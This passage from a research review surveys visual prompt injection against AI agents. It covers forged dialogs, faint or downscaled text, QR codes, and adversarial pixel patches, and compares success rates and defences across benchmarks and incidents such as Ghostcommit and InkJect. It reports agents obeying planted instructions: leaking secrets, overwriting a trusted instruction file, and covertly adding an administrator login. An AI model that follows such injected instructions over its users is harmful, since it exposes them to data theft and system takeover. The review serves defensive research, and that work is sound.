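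*MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent of these tests, also used forged system alerts. It put them, along with fake dialogs and document notices, into 1,083 recorded tasks and gave the tasks to nine models. On desktop tasks, GPT-5 chose the attacker's button in 75.1% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 73.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 42.6%. On web tasks, the rates were 44.0%, 27.5% and 30.5%, respectively. The test did not execute the clicks, so these figures measure the models' choices rather than completed harms. It also gave the attacker generous access, since the attacker could study the recorded task and choose when to draw a system dialog over the screen.

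Some of the agents' standing instructions told them to deal with dialogs on their own, which may have made the attacks more likely to succeed. When Cui and colleagues removed that guidance and told the agents to treat screen content as evidence instead of orders, the average attack success rate fell only from 55.2% to 50.6%. They also counted cases in which an agent adopted the attacker's goal, or dropped its own task, without hitting the right spot on the screen. Including these cases raises Claude's desktop figure from 42.6% to 78.9%, so a model can look safe in such a test because it misses the target.

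### Repeat-After-Me

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, September 2026) found that an attacker mostly cannot control the strongest models tested just by showing them a sentence, although the studies above could suggest otherwise. The attacker usually has to refine the text first through repeated queries to the target model. The paper tests GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open models. Its attack adds a small amount of readable text to an image and needs no access to the model's weights.

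Each scenario in the experiment had 100 tasks, built from images of documents and ordinary questions about them. In the tool scenario, the model also had access to a tool, such as one that pays a bill, and was instructed to use it only if the user's request explicitly required it. The user's question had nothing to do with the tool, so the planted request could not pass as a natural next step. An attack succeeded only if the model called the exact tool with the exact arguments the attacker had chosen, in the format needed to run it. The attack failed if the model only said it would call the tool, or if it got one argument wrong.

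In the privacy scenario, the model's standing instructions contained invented personal details and an order to keep them secret. The attacker succeeded if a chosen detail appeared in the answer.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues ran earlier methods on the same tasks. These were a plain written instruction in the style of VPI-Bench and three kinds of pixel perturbation. They computed the perturbations on freely available models, hoping these would also work on the target. The table shows the share of tasks in which each attack succeeded.

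| Model | Tool call: perturbations from other models, best of three | Tool call: plain instruction | Tool call: refined text | Private detail: refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 18% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 24% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The perturbations almost never worked. Two of the three methods failed on every model in both scenarios. One of these was a method that Chen, Tsai and colleagues built to be stronger than its predecessors, with no limit on how much it could change the image. They suggest that the target is too narrow. A perturbation can fool a classifier just by pushing an image across a boundary into the wrong category, but to trigger a tool call it has to make a model other than the one it was computed on produce an exact string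 of many tokens, while the user's question steers that model toward another answer. The experiment did not test perturbations computed on the target model itself, so its results do not cover them.

The 47% is the share of tasks in which the search eventually found an image that worked, with more than a thousand queries allowed per task. It does not measure how likely a stranger's picture is to hijack an agent that sees it. Text that the attacker had not refined for the task succeeded on only 6% of tasks for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The search also used the user's actual question, which a stranger posting a picture would rarely know.

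Two further tests gave the attacker less information about the target. In the first, the researchers showed images refined against Claude Opus 4.7 to other models, and the attack succeeded in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the second, they kept the same model but moved the refined text to a different document with a different question, and the rates were 30% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini. An attacker who can practise on the right model therefore keeps roughly two thirds of the original success rate without knowing the user's question. The paper doesn't report results for cases where both the model and the question are unfamiliar, as they would be for a stranger who posts an image and waits.

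The results on commercial models may not fully carry over to screen agents, because the document image was part of the user's own message. An agent's screenshots can instead reach the model as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority than the user. Chen, Tsai and colleagues expect their attack to be weaker in that case but did not test it. The role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues give some reason to doubt that labeling a screenshot as tool output would help much, though they used only text.

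The researchers also tested a more realistic agent, OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can change files on its owner's machine. They simulated OpenClaw connected to a Discord channel, where the attacker was another member who could send text and an image. The attacker tried to overwrite a file that the agent loads as trusted instructions every time it starts. Text alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text with a refined image succeeded in 90% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then sent one such message and image to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a script they had chosen.

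The altered file in that demonstration stays in place after the run, so a later request that the agent would normally refuse can appear to have its owner's permission. However, the demonstration involves an attacker with two channels, so it doesn't show what an image could do alone.

### Why plain instructions look strong in one study and weak in another

In VPI-Bench, attacks using plain written instructions succeeded up to 100% of the time. In *Repeat-After-Me*, instructions modelled on the same examples triggered 0% to 18% of the tool calls on commercial models and no leaks of private details. Both results can be right because the studies differ in almost everything except the style of the instructions.

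The models are the most obvious difference. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) reran a sample of VPI-Bench's pages on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agent attempted the planted task in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups and 5 of 20 with chat messages or emails, and completions would be fewer still. VPI-Bench's attempt rates for pop-ups on browser-use agents had been close to 100%, so the newer models clearly resist these pop-ups much better. With only 20 runs for messages and emails, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, which overlaps with some of the original results.

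Saban's wider benchmark supports the idea that newer models have learned to resist familiar wording. Handwritten attacks on web pages succeeded in 0 of 140 multi-step tasks on the same two models, and an automated search limited to five tries per case did no better. But one kind of malicious instruction file succeeded 40 times out of 40 against Sonnet 4.6 working as a coding agent. Saban attributes the difference to developers training hardest against attacks on web pages, because researchers have published so many of them. If so, the resistance may not carry over to document images, desktop alerts or other places where strangers can write.

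The user's task matters too. Replying to an email gives an agent a reason to send something, and a pop-up can look like an obstacle it must clear to continue, but a question about a scanned document gives the model no reason to pay a bill. In VPI-Bench, results for replying and summarising differed by 80 points with the same model, so the difference in tasks alone could account for much of the disagreement.

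Differences in scoring and in how the instruction reaches the model also favour higher attack success rates in VPI-Bench. Its agents could take many steps and recover from early mistakes, and its browser-use agents could read the instruction as text. In *Repeat-After-Me*, the instruction came only through the image, and one misspelled argument counted as a failure. No study has varied these factors one at a time on the same models, so how much each contributes is unknown.

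### Simple defences

Chen, Tsai and colleagues also tested seven basic defences against the images they had refined for the tool scenario. Two add to the model's standing instructions. Two degrade the image to try to make the planted text harder to read. The other three use a second model to transcribe the text in the image, then give the first model the transcript along with the image.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
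|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Order to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Order to call only tools the user has requested | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Transcript with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
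| Full transcript, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No single defence brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three models, and the most effective one differed by model. Warnings in the system prompt helped Claude and Gemini a good deal but GPT-5.5 hardly at all. Marking the full transcript as untrusted worked better for GPT-5.5 and Gemini than removing suspicious passages from it, perhaps because the model can still see the text in the image and marking guides how it treats that text. Lower resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but it would also leave an agent unable to read small print on the page.

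All these figures overstate how well the defences work, because the attacks weren't adaptive and the researchers had refined every image against an undefended model. The trial is useful mainly for showing that the simple fixes leave gaps even when attackers don't try to get around them.

*Repeat-After-Me*, *MMA-SafetyBench* and Saban's rerun all used older models, and stronger ones have come out since. By October 2026, the robotics study *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) was using OpenAI's Astra and Sol, Anthropic's Fable and Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but it measured their skill, not their resistance to planted instructions. The percentages from those three earlier experiments may be too high for today's agents, as VPI-Bench's pop-up figures already were for GPT-5.4, or too low, since an attacker can now use a stronger model to refine the text.

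## QR codes, faint text and other carriers people do not read

Anyone who looked could read the pop-ups, emails and privacy policies in the tests of screen agents. Some other carriers hold messages that people can't read, so nobody can notice them before the agent acts. Computed pixel patterns are one such carrier, but they contain no words, and the table covers only carriers that hold a written message.

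| Carrier | Who or what can read it | What a person watching the screen can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | People and models | The message and the agent's reaction |
| Faint text | Models | The agent's reaction |
| Text that appears after downscaling | Models | The agent's reaction, or the message if the software displays the smaller copy |
| QR code | A decoder, usually a separate program | The presence of a code, but not its contents, and the agent's reaction |

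A person who relies on the agent's reaction to reveal an attack will notice it late, if at all. They may notice an unexpected click or a new window, but a few extra lines in a long file are easy to miss. People may also fail to catch an attack in text they can read. In the small-print experiment, 38 of the 39 people accepted the malicious privacy policy.

Emoji-like sequences and rebus puzzles, in which pictures stand for words or parts of words, don't fit neatly into the table. NVIDIA describes prompt injection through both. A person can see every symbol and might solve the puzzle, but has little reason to suspect a command. Software that searches images for written commands finds no sentence to flag. NVIDIA therefore argues that defenders should filter inputs less and check outputs more. That makes sense here, because the puzzle does harm only if it changes what the agent produces.

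### QR codes

A QR code stores a short piece of text, often a web address, as a grid of dark and light squares. A decoder locates the code by the large markers in three of its corners, reads the squares as ones and zeros, corrects any errors and converts the result into characters. An agent can't follow instructions in the code until a model or a tool decodes it. The agent then has an ordinary link or piece of text from an untrusted source. If it is a link, the attack succeeds only if the agent opens it and is misled by the page.

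The model might decode a QR code unaided, or the agent might pass it to a decoding program. The evidence on both is thin. As of December 2026, no published study appears to be devoted to whether current models can decode QR codes by themselves, or to whether agents follow what the codes contain. Success rates for readable text can't be used to estimate success rates for QR codes.

Separate decoders are common, and some need less human involvement than a phone does. *EgoQR* (2024) describes a QR reader for wearable devices. A phone user points the camera at a code and adjusts it until the scan works, but a wearable takes a single picture. Its users expect it to find and decode codes anywhere in their field of vision, so they may never choose a particular code to scan. *EgoQR* is about reading codes efficiently, not about attacks.

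The closest figures are for invisible Unicode characters. In a second-hand account of one experiment, Future Humanism reports that models without tools followed instructions hidden in these characters in 0.1% to 16.9% of cases. With tools, the models could write code to decode the characters, and the range rose to 1.6% to 71.2%. Claude Haiku's rate rose from 0.8% to 49.2%. Tools can therefore make an unreadable carrier usable, but these characters don't appear in a screenshot, and decoding them is a different task from decoding a QR code.

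### Faint text

A model can obey faint text only if it can read it. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model does both. They wrote commands onto photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and gave each picture to GPT-4-turbo five times. The commands told the model to output a chosen text instead of describing the picture, and a trial succeeded if the model did so. The attacker had only black-box access to the model.

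Conspicuous text succeeded in 73% to 100% of trials, depending on the wording, but the rate fell steeply as the text became harder to see. When the researchers tested eight of the wordings at five small font sizes, the average success rate fell from 37.9% at the largest size to zero at the smallest.

They then blended the text into the background. The best of many combinations succeeded in 64% of trials, the figure the paper highlights. That result is far from typical, since the same wording succeeded in 18% of trials at the lowest contrast tested, and two other ways of blending text peaked at 25% and 10%. The paper describes the text as nearly invisible but reports no test of whether people notice it.

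The 64% figure for GPT-4-turbo is a poor guide to what faint text would do to a current agent. The model dates from 2023, and the picture was its only input, so the planted command didn't have to compete with a user's task, as it normally would in an agent. In *Repeat-After-Me*, which included a user question, unrefined visible text triggered the tool call in only 6% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The competing question probably explains only part of the gap, because those models were newer and the attacker's goal was harder.

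Nagaraja and colleagues note that attackers must give up some concealment to make an attack more reliable, and that defenders can exploit this. A modest clean-up of the image might remove text that the model could barely read.

Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask its assistant about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that instructions in barely noticeable text, placed in an image on the page, could make the assistant misuse its browser tools. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Their demonstration did not include a success rate.

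Comet's code isn't public, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the model read the faint text directly or separate text-recognition software extracted it first. If the software extracted it, the words would reach the model as plain text, and the model's ability to read faint text in images would hardly matter. Whether an agent can read a carrier therefore depends on the product as well as the image.

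Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw to Perplexity on October 1, told the company the next day that they would publish, and published on October 21. Their post mentions no reply from Perplexity.

The assistant works with the user's logged-in accounts, so the browser's usual barriers between websites don't contain the damage. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers keep agent features separate from ordinary browsing and use them only when the user explicitly asks. Requiring an explicit request wouldn't have stopped the Comet attack on its own, since the user took the screenshot. Their post also describes a flaw in another AI browser, Fellou, which somewhat resisted hidden instructions. Better detection of hidden text would not have fixed this flaw, because visible instructions on an attacker's page could still divert Fellou if the user just asked it to open the page.

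### Text that appears when software shrinks an image

When software shrinks an image before it reaches the model, it computes each pixel of the smaller copy from pixels in the original, and many different originals can produce nearly the same small copy. An attacker can therefore make a picture that looks harmless at full size but contains readable text once shrunk. The idea builds on a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig, according to TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware*. İncidelen and colleagues made related two-phrase images, in which models read one phrase at full size and the other in a small copy.

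Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) applied the idea to prompt injection. In the security firm's main demonstration, a user gave an innocent-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The smaller copy contained instructions, and the model followed them by sending data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Zapier, a service that connects apps, handled the tool calls, and its default configuration approved every call without asking the user.

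The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, which is not a Google product. Trail of Bits does not report success rates or any reply from Google or Genspark.

Looking closely at the original image doesn't help with this carrier. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one. Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, failing that, to show users exactly what the model receives. A preview is a good safeguard for a single upload, but an agent may take a new screenshot at every step, and few people would check them all. The firm considers systematic protection the strongest defence, including a rule that text in an image can't start a sensitive tool call without the user's confirmation.

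The attacker also has to work out how each product shrinks images, as Trail of Bits did for the systems it tested. The attack may be harder through a picture on a web page, because the browser often resizes the picture before the agent takes a screenshot. This did not happen in the Gemini CLI demonstration, because the user submitted the file directly.

### Images that nobody opens

Two reports from July 2026 describe instructions in image files stored alongside software code. One covers Ghostcommit, an attack that relies mainly on reviewers not opening the image. Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed it on July 11, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

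The attack begins with a pull request, a proposal to change a shared software project. The changes include an image containing instructions and a text file that directs coding agents to the image. An agent reads the image only after the project has accepted the changes and a developer has asked the agent for routine work. It then copies the project's passwords and access keys into the new code in disguised form. Like the OpenClaw demonstration, the attack uses text as well as an image.

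Putting malicious instructions in an image gets them past code reviewers. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack* reports that the AI review tools Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit flagged the instructions as high severity when the researchers wrote them in plain text. Those tools skip images by default, and human reviewers seldom open them. The researchers also examined 6,480 pull requests in 300 very active public projects and found that 73% of the accepted ones had received no substantive review from a person or a bot, so many projects might have let the plain-text version through too.

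Whether the secrets leaked depended heavily on the coding tool. With Claude Sonnet as the model, Cursor and Antigravity leaked them, while Claude Code refused, according to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026). Claude Code also refused with every other model the researchers tried in it. NSFOCUS concludes that a tool's security boundaries matter more than the model's alignment, but the refusal doesn't fit that conclusion well, because Sonnet read the instructions in Claude Code and declined to follow them, explaining that leaking secrets would be inappropriate. The model's judgement prevented the leak, though something in the tool, perhaps its standing instructions, must have influenced that judgement. Neither account includes a reply from the makers of Cursor or Antigravity.

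The other report concerns InkJect, the security company DeepKeep's name for its own findings. Davison (2026) explains in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* that the attacker puts an image with nearly invisible instructions in a public code repository. The model encounters the image when a developer asks for a feature that draws on that repository. In one test, the developer wanted a simple information page for a website. Without telling the developer, the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that gave the attacker full access. Someone watching would have had to inspect the finished code to catch this.

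DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. It informed OpenAI and Anthropic, but Davison does not report a response from either company or any success rates.

DeepKeep's technology chief, Yossi Altevet, says the company manipulated models that would have refused the same attack as text. But Balakrishnan and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts worked less often on GPT-4o and Claude as images than as text. The findings could both be correct, because a request to add a login system looks much more ordinary than most jailbreak prompts. Without success rates for the text and image versions of DeepKeep's attack, it is hard to say how much difference the image made.

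### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers and security companies carried out all these attacks, and none of the accounts identifies a real victim. NSFOCUS calls Ghostcommit a security incident, but Malwarebytes more accurately calls it a proof of concept. For the Comet flaw, OffSeq's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* lists no known exploits in the wild. PetaPixel's *Seemingly Harmless Photos Could Be Used to Hack AI Agents* (2025) reports that researchers who study computed pixel patterns knew of no cases outside controlled experiments, though their statement is more than a year old.

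Attacks through these carriers are harder to trace than attacks through ordinary text, so a lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that they are rare. A user who finds a strange email in the sent folder may never connect it with a picture that looked harmless. An investigator who suspects the picture would need the exact copy the model received, because some hidden text becomes readable only after the image is downscaled. But attackers may also have little reason to hide their instructions while visible text still diverts some agents, which would explain the lack of cases just as well.

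## Pixel patterns confined to one part of the screen

The attacker computes small changes to an ordinary picture's pixels that make one particular model more likely to produce the output the attacker wants. A person still sees the original picture, perhaps a little grainier. Unlike faint text or a QR code, which someone with the right tool could read, the pixel pattern contains no words, so enlarging the picture, raising its contrast or running text recognition on it does not reveal a message.

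An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which small change to each pixel would help the attack. Changing one pixel does almost nothing, but a seventh of a 1920 by 1080 screen holds about 296,000 pixels, and the effects of changing all of them can add up. Because the changes are calculated for one model's weights, they may do nothing to another model, whereas any model that reads English can understand a written order to delete a file.

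### Malicious Image Patches

In 2025, Aichberger and colleagues computed such patterns for agents that operate a Windows computer and called them Malicious Image Patches. The attacker controlled either the middle of the desktop wallpaper or the picture in a post on Bluesky, a social network. The wallpaper region covered about a seventh of the screenshot, and the picture about a ninth. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 Vision, a family of open models from Meta, and most tests used a version with 11 billion parameters.

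The researchers designed some patterns to make the model write a short program that exhausts the computer's memory, and others to make it write one that opens a pornographic website. A trial counted as a success only if the model's output matched the attacker's program exactly, which is strict because a slightly different program might do the same harm. The percentages measure only whether the text matched, not whether the program then ran and did what the attacker intended. An exact match would probably run, because these agents execute any Python code the model writes in the right format.

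The researchers made the patterns using up to 12 tasks and 12 screens for each setting, and kept 12 other tasks and 12 other screens for testing. They ran the tests both with the models' usual randomness in choosing words switched off and with all of it left in. The ranges in the table cover both programs and, except in the last row, both settings.

| Pattern made for | Tested on | Success without randomness | Success with full randomness |
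|---|---|---|---|
| One task and screen | The same task and screen | 100% | 100% |
| One task and screen | New tasks, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One task and screen | Same task, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Many tasks and screens | New tasks and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| Many tasks and screens | New tasks and screens, different parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Many tasks and screens | New task and screens, after several steps (Bluesky only) | 42–67% | 38–45% |

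A pattern made for one screen failed on every new screen, so it would be nearly useless to an attacker who can't know what else the victim has open. Patterns made for many screens succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials on tasks and screens that the researchers had not used to make them.

The pattern stayed in the same place on the new screens, though. On the desktop, the icons moved around but never covered it. On Bluesky, the post with the pattern always came first, and only the posts after it changed.

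The attack's success also depended on the agent's screen parser, which draws the numbered boxes. Replacing the parser with another lowered the success rate to between 24% and 98%, even though the page and the pattern stayed the same.

For the test in the last row, the agent started from an empty desktop with a request to summarise the latest posts on Bluesky. It took one to ten steps to reach the posts, and its input then included a record of those steps. The attack's success rate on new screens was between 38% and 67%. This test comes closest to a real attack, but the figures are still somewhat too high because the researchers inserted the pattern directly into the screenshot, so no browser had resized or compressed it.

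### AgentHijack

In *AgentHijack*, published in September 2026, Liu and colleagues put their patterns on web pages that the agents opened in a browser, and checked whether any damage followed. They tested five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on 120 cases each, combining 15 harmful goals, such as copying a private key or stopping a service, with two web pages and four harmless tasks. All tests ran on the researchers' own pages and virtual machines.

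| Model | Target text | Valid action | Intended damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 | 80 | 67 |
| Aguvis-7B | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85 | 52 | 17 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 95 | 60 | 8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| All five (of 600) | 507 | 282 | 122 |

The overall success rate is the product of the rates at each step:

$$\frac{507}{600} \times \frac{282}{507} \times \frac{122}{282} = 0.845 \times 0.556 \times 0.433 = 0.203$$

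The attack failed in 93 cases because the model never wrote the target text. In another 225, or 44% of the cases with the target text, the parser did not accept the intended action. In another 160, or 57% of the cases with a valid action, the action did no damage.

This calculation treats the three counts as stages of the same run, which may not be quite right. The paper's appendix defines the text measure on live runs, but its main text in places describes it as an offline result from stored screenshots. If many of the 507 are offline hits, part of the loss of 225 happened because the live page degraded the pattern before it reached the model. Liu and colleagues name rendering, cropping and compression as causes of failure.

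Other attacks failed because the agents did not carry them out correctly. Aguvis often wrote explanations or malformed fragments where the parser needed a command, and EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting. The two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task. Even after the parser had accepted an action, the agent could type into the wrong window, do things in the wrong order or leave a command incomplete.

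The text measure can be misleading on its own. UI-TARS produced the target text in all 120 cases but did the intended damage in none. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest of the five models, accounts for 67 of the 122 damaging cases. The larger Qwen model accounts for only 17, but this is weak evidence that size protects an agent, because it compares only two models and each faced a different pattern.

The choice of harmless tasks probably made the attack easier. All four already required the agent to open a terminal (a window for typing commands), so the attack only added one more command to type there. In VPI-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted planted tasks far more often when the user had asked for something similar. The damage rate might therefore be lower when the user only wants a page summarised.

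Users could easily miss an attack like this. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file for the attacker, and then returned to installing the program the user had asked for.

### What happens when the pattern moves

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a pattern worked only in the position they had made it for. It produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials in its original position, but in 0 of 96 trials across eight surrounding positions. Harmless pictures never triggered the attack, and random noise didn't reliably produce the target text, so the effect depended on both the specific pattern and its position.

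Pixel patterns are probably sensitive to position because an image encoder divides a screenshot into a grid of squares. Moving a pattern by a few pixels changes the mix of pixels in each square, and resizing adds to the problem by blending the pixels differently. Even a move by exactly one square changes the position that the model encodes for the content. Text still works after these changes because a word remains legible when it moves slightly.

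The 0 of 96 is consistent with the success of Malicious Image Patches on new screens because the two studies tested different changes. Liu and colleagues moved the pattern, while Aichberger and colleagues left it in place and changed what surrounded it. In both studies, patterns worked only under the kinds of change that the researchers had allowed for when computing them. The patterns that Aichberger and colleagues made for one screen failed completely on new surroundings, as Liu and colleagues' pattern did in new positions.

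If that is the reason, a pattern should still work after being moved if its maker planned for movement. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that shop and make bookings on websites. The attacker controlled one picture on the page, such as a product photo, and wanted the agent to click on that item. When the picture appeared in other slots, the average success rate fell only from 96.8% to 85.6%. It was 80.0% when the neighbouring pictures changed as well.

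The attacker's goal was easier here than in *AgentHijack*. The user already wanted an item of this kind, and four items on the page fitted the request, so the pattern only had to sway the model's choice among them. In *AgentHijack*, Liu and colleagues' pattern had to make the model write a terminal command unrelated to the user's task. The picture here also moved only between slots of similar size, never to an arbitrary part of the screen. The experiment shows that pixel patterns don't always depend on position, but it doesn't show that a pattern for a terminal command could tolerate movement as well as this one did.

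An easier goal also helps to explain why so many of these attacks ended in a completed action, since clicking on a labelled item leaves an agent few chances to make mistakes. Across 2,250 tasks and six open models, the browser clicked on the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases on average, counting only tasks that the agents could complete without an attack. One agent's rates were only 69% to 80% on home-services sites, where the pictures were often smaller. Requests there also often concerned qualities that a photo doesn't show, such as a babysitter's experience, so picture size may not be the only reason.

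### Changing the image without adding text

In all these tests, the attacker had the model's weights. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker without them in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*. They built one agent that writes recipes from photos of ingredients and another that writes poems from landscape photos, then tried to make both do unrelated tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. They ran each agent on two open models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. An earlier attack that changes only the image had a 0% success rate for every combination of agent, model and task.

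CrossInject changes the image, adds an instruction to a document or web page that the agent consults, and adds a computed string to the user's request. In the sentiment task, the full method succeeded in 90% of trials on average. Without the image changes, it still succeeded in 72%, and adding random noise to the image instead did no better. The image changes therefore added about 18 points, but only when the added text already contained instructions for the agent.

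CrossInject only weakly supports the idea that images can hijack an agent without text. The attacker must also be able to rewrite the user's request, and someone who can do that has little need of a doctored photo. The researchers changed whole images, not small regions, except in a test with a small vehicle facing a stop sign. A plain text instruction made the vehicle ignore the sign in 4 of 10 runs, and CrossInject, with a pattern on the sign, did so in 9 of 10. Ten runs are very few, and the pattern's own contribution is unknown because CrossInject also improved the text.

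An altered image can also change a model's answer without giving the attacker any control over what the answer says. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) collected 6,615 pairs of answers from four small open models, with one answer in each pair to a clean picture and the other to an altered copy. The alteration changed the answer in 66.4% of pairs, but only 50 pairs (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's chosen phrase, and only 2 contained the phrase itself. Counting every changed answer as a success would therefore give a rate almost 90 times higher than counting only those with content related to the phrase.

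The low rate may be largely due to the method. Liu and Lao first computed a pattern for a group of models, then used another network to transfer it onto ordinary photos. They note that this transfer erases part of the attacker's message. Patterns computed directly for one model, as in *AgentHijack*, keep much more of it. Still, the few successes in *VisInject* came mostly from pictures resembling screenshots or documents, which are the kind of images a computer-use agent usually processes.

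### Models the pattern was not made for

Aichberger and colleagues computed one pattern for three Llama 3.2 models together, and it succeeded on all three in more than 90% of trials. It never succeeded on a fourth model, the 90-billion-parameter base model, even though the instruction-tuned version of that model was among the three.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, had already found the same obstacle when testing more than 40 open models. Their computed images jailbroke every model they attacked directly but hardly any others, even when two models shared an image encoder or a language model. The images partly transferred between models that differed only in some extra training data, and between versions of one model saved at different points in training. Transfer weakened as training went on, so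 a routine model update might disable a pattern. However, an image computed on eight near-copies of a target worked almost as well on some targets as one computed on the target itself.

Han and colleagues had more success with their shopping patterns. Between closely related models, the patterns worked in 81% to 94% of cases, and between different families in 4.5% to 24%. The length of the required output may explain much of the difference from the 0% that Aichberger and colleagues found. Suppose that a pattern gives each token a 90% chance of being right, provided that all the earlier ones were. The chance of getting all $n$ tokens right is then

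$$P(n) = 0.9^n$$

which is 43% for a click command of 8 tokens, 3% for a program of 33 tokens and 0.4% for one of 52. The two programs in the Malicious Image Patches study were 33 and 52 tokens long. In both studies, the pattern did make the attacker's output more likely on unfamiliar models, but usually not by enough to change what the agent did. A success rate of zero can therefore conceal a real but weak effect.

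Patterns transfer much better when they only make a model misrecognise a picture. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed patterns on freely available CLIP models and tried them on commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. In 22% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the goal, the patterns made the models mistake one person for another or accept pictures that a content filter should reject. A newer method had an average success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026).

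So the difference between false evidence and commands matters for pixel patterns as well as for words. False evidence can work on a model the attacker has never had access to, but commands mostly don't, as *Repeat-After-Me* also found when it tried perturbations made on other models against commercial ones. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests that these attacks fail because an image attack disturbs a model's internal representations, which differ between models, whereas a text attack reaches all language models in a shared form.

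That can't be the whole explanation, because patterns that cause misrecognition are images too. Zhang and colleagues attribute their success to basic visual features that different models share. Perhaps image encoders trained on similar photos learn to detect similar features, but models differ in how they get from those features to an exact command. An agent that misidentifies a product could still buy the wrong one without obeying any command. But Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter a whole picture, so their success rates may not hold for a small region of a busy screenshot.

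### Limits of the attack and limits of the tests

An attacker seems to need the target's weights, or very similar models, to make any agent follow a specific command through a pixel pattern alone. Every high success rate for commands given this way depended on such access, and the failures without it include large commercial models as well as small open ones. CrossInject did well without it, but only with the help of added text. Closed models therefore have some protection as long as their weights stay secret. Freely downloadable models lack that protection because an attacker can download them too. Whatever the model, the attacker's region must also appear on the agent's screen and be large enough to have an effect.

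The patterns depend on the layout and their exact position more because of how the researchers made them. Aichberger and colleagues largely overcame the dependence on layout, and Han and colleagues greatly reduced the dependence on position in attacks with a simpler goal. A stranger who posts a picture would still have to allow for many things at once, including scrolling, zoom, window size and how the agent's software resizes the screenshot. None of these studies varied all of them together.

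In *AgentHijack*, the attacks that failed after the agent produced the target text may have failed mostly because the tested models were small. A more capable agent would make fewer formatting mistakes and could recover after typing into the wrong window, so more of the 507 cases might end in damage. It might also notice that a command is unrelated to the user's task and decline to run it. The study can't show which effect would be stronger. The success of Malicious Image Patches on a 90-billion-parameter model suggests that size alone doesn't prevent the attack, but that model dates from 2024. None of these studies tests a pattern made directly for one of today's closed models, which would require the developer's cooperation.

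Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a tiny success rate would matter at scale. If agents had hundreds of millions of users, a pattern that worked one time in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes every user has the same small chance of being hit. Their own results suggest that the risk would be high for people whose agents run on the targeted model and close to zero for everyone else, so the number of compromised computers would depend mainly on how many people use the same open model.

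## What it means for visual meaning to have a location

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute pixel patterns and also search the model for the image tokens that hold a particular object or word. An attacker might then learn which part of a picture to alter, and a defender might learn which part to remove or watch. Papers often describe information as "localised" in a model, but they use the word for several different claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

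### One street sign, four claims

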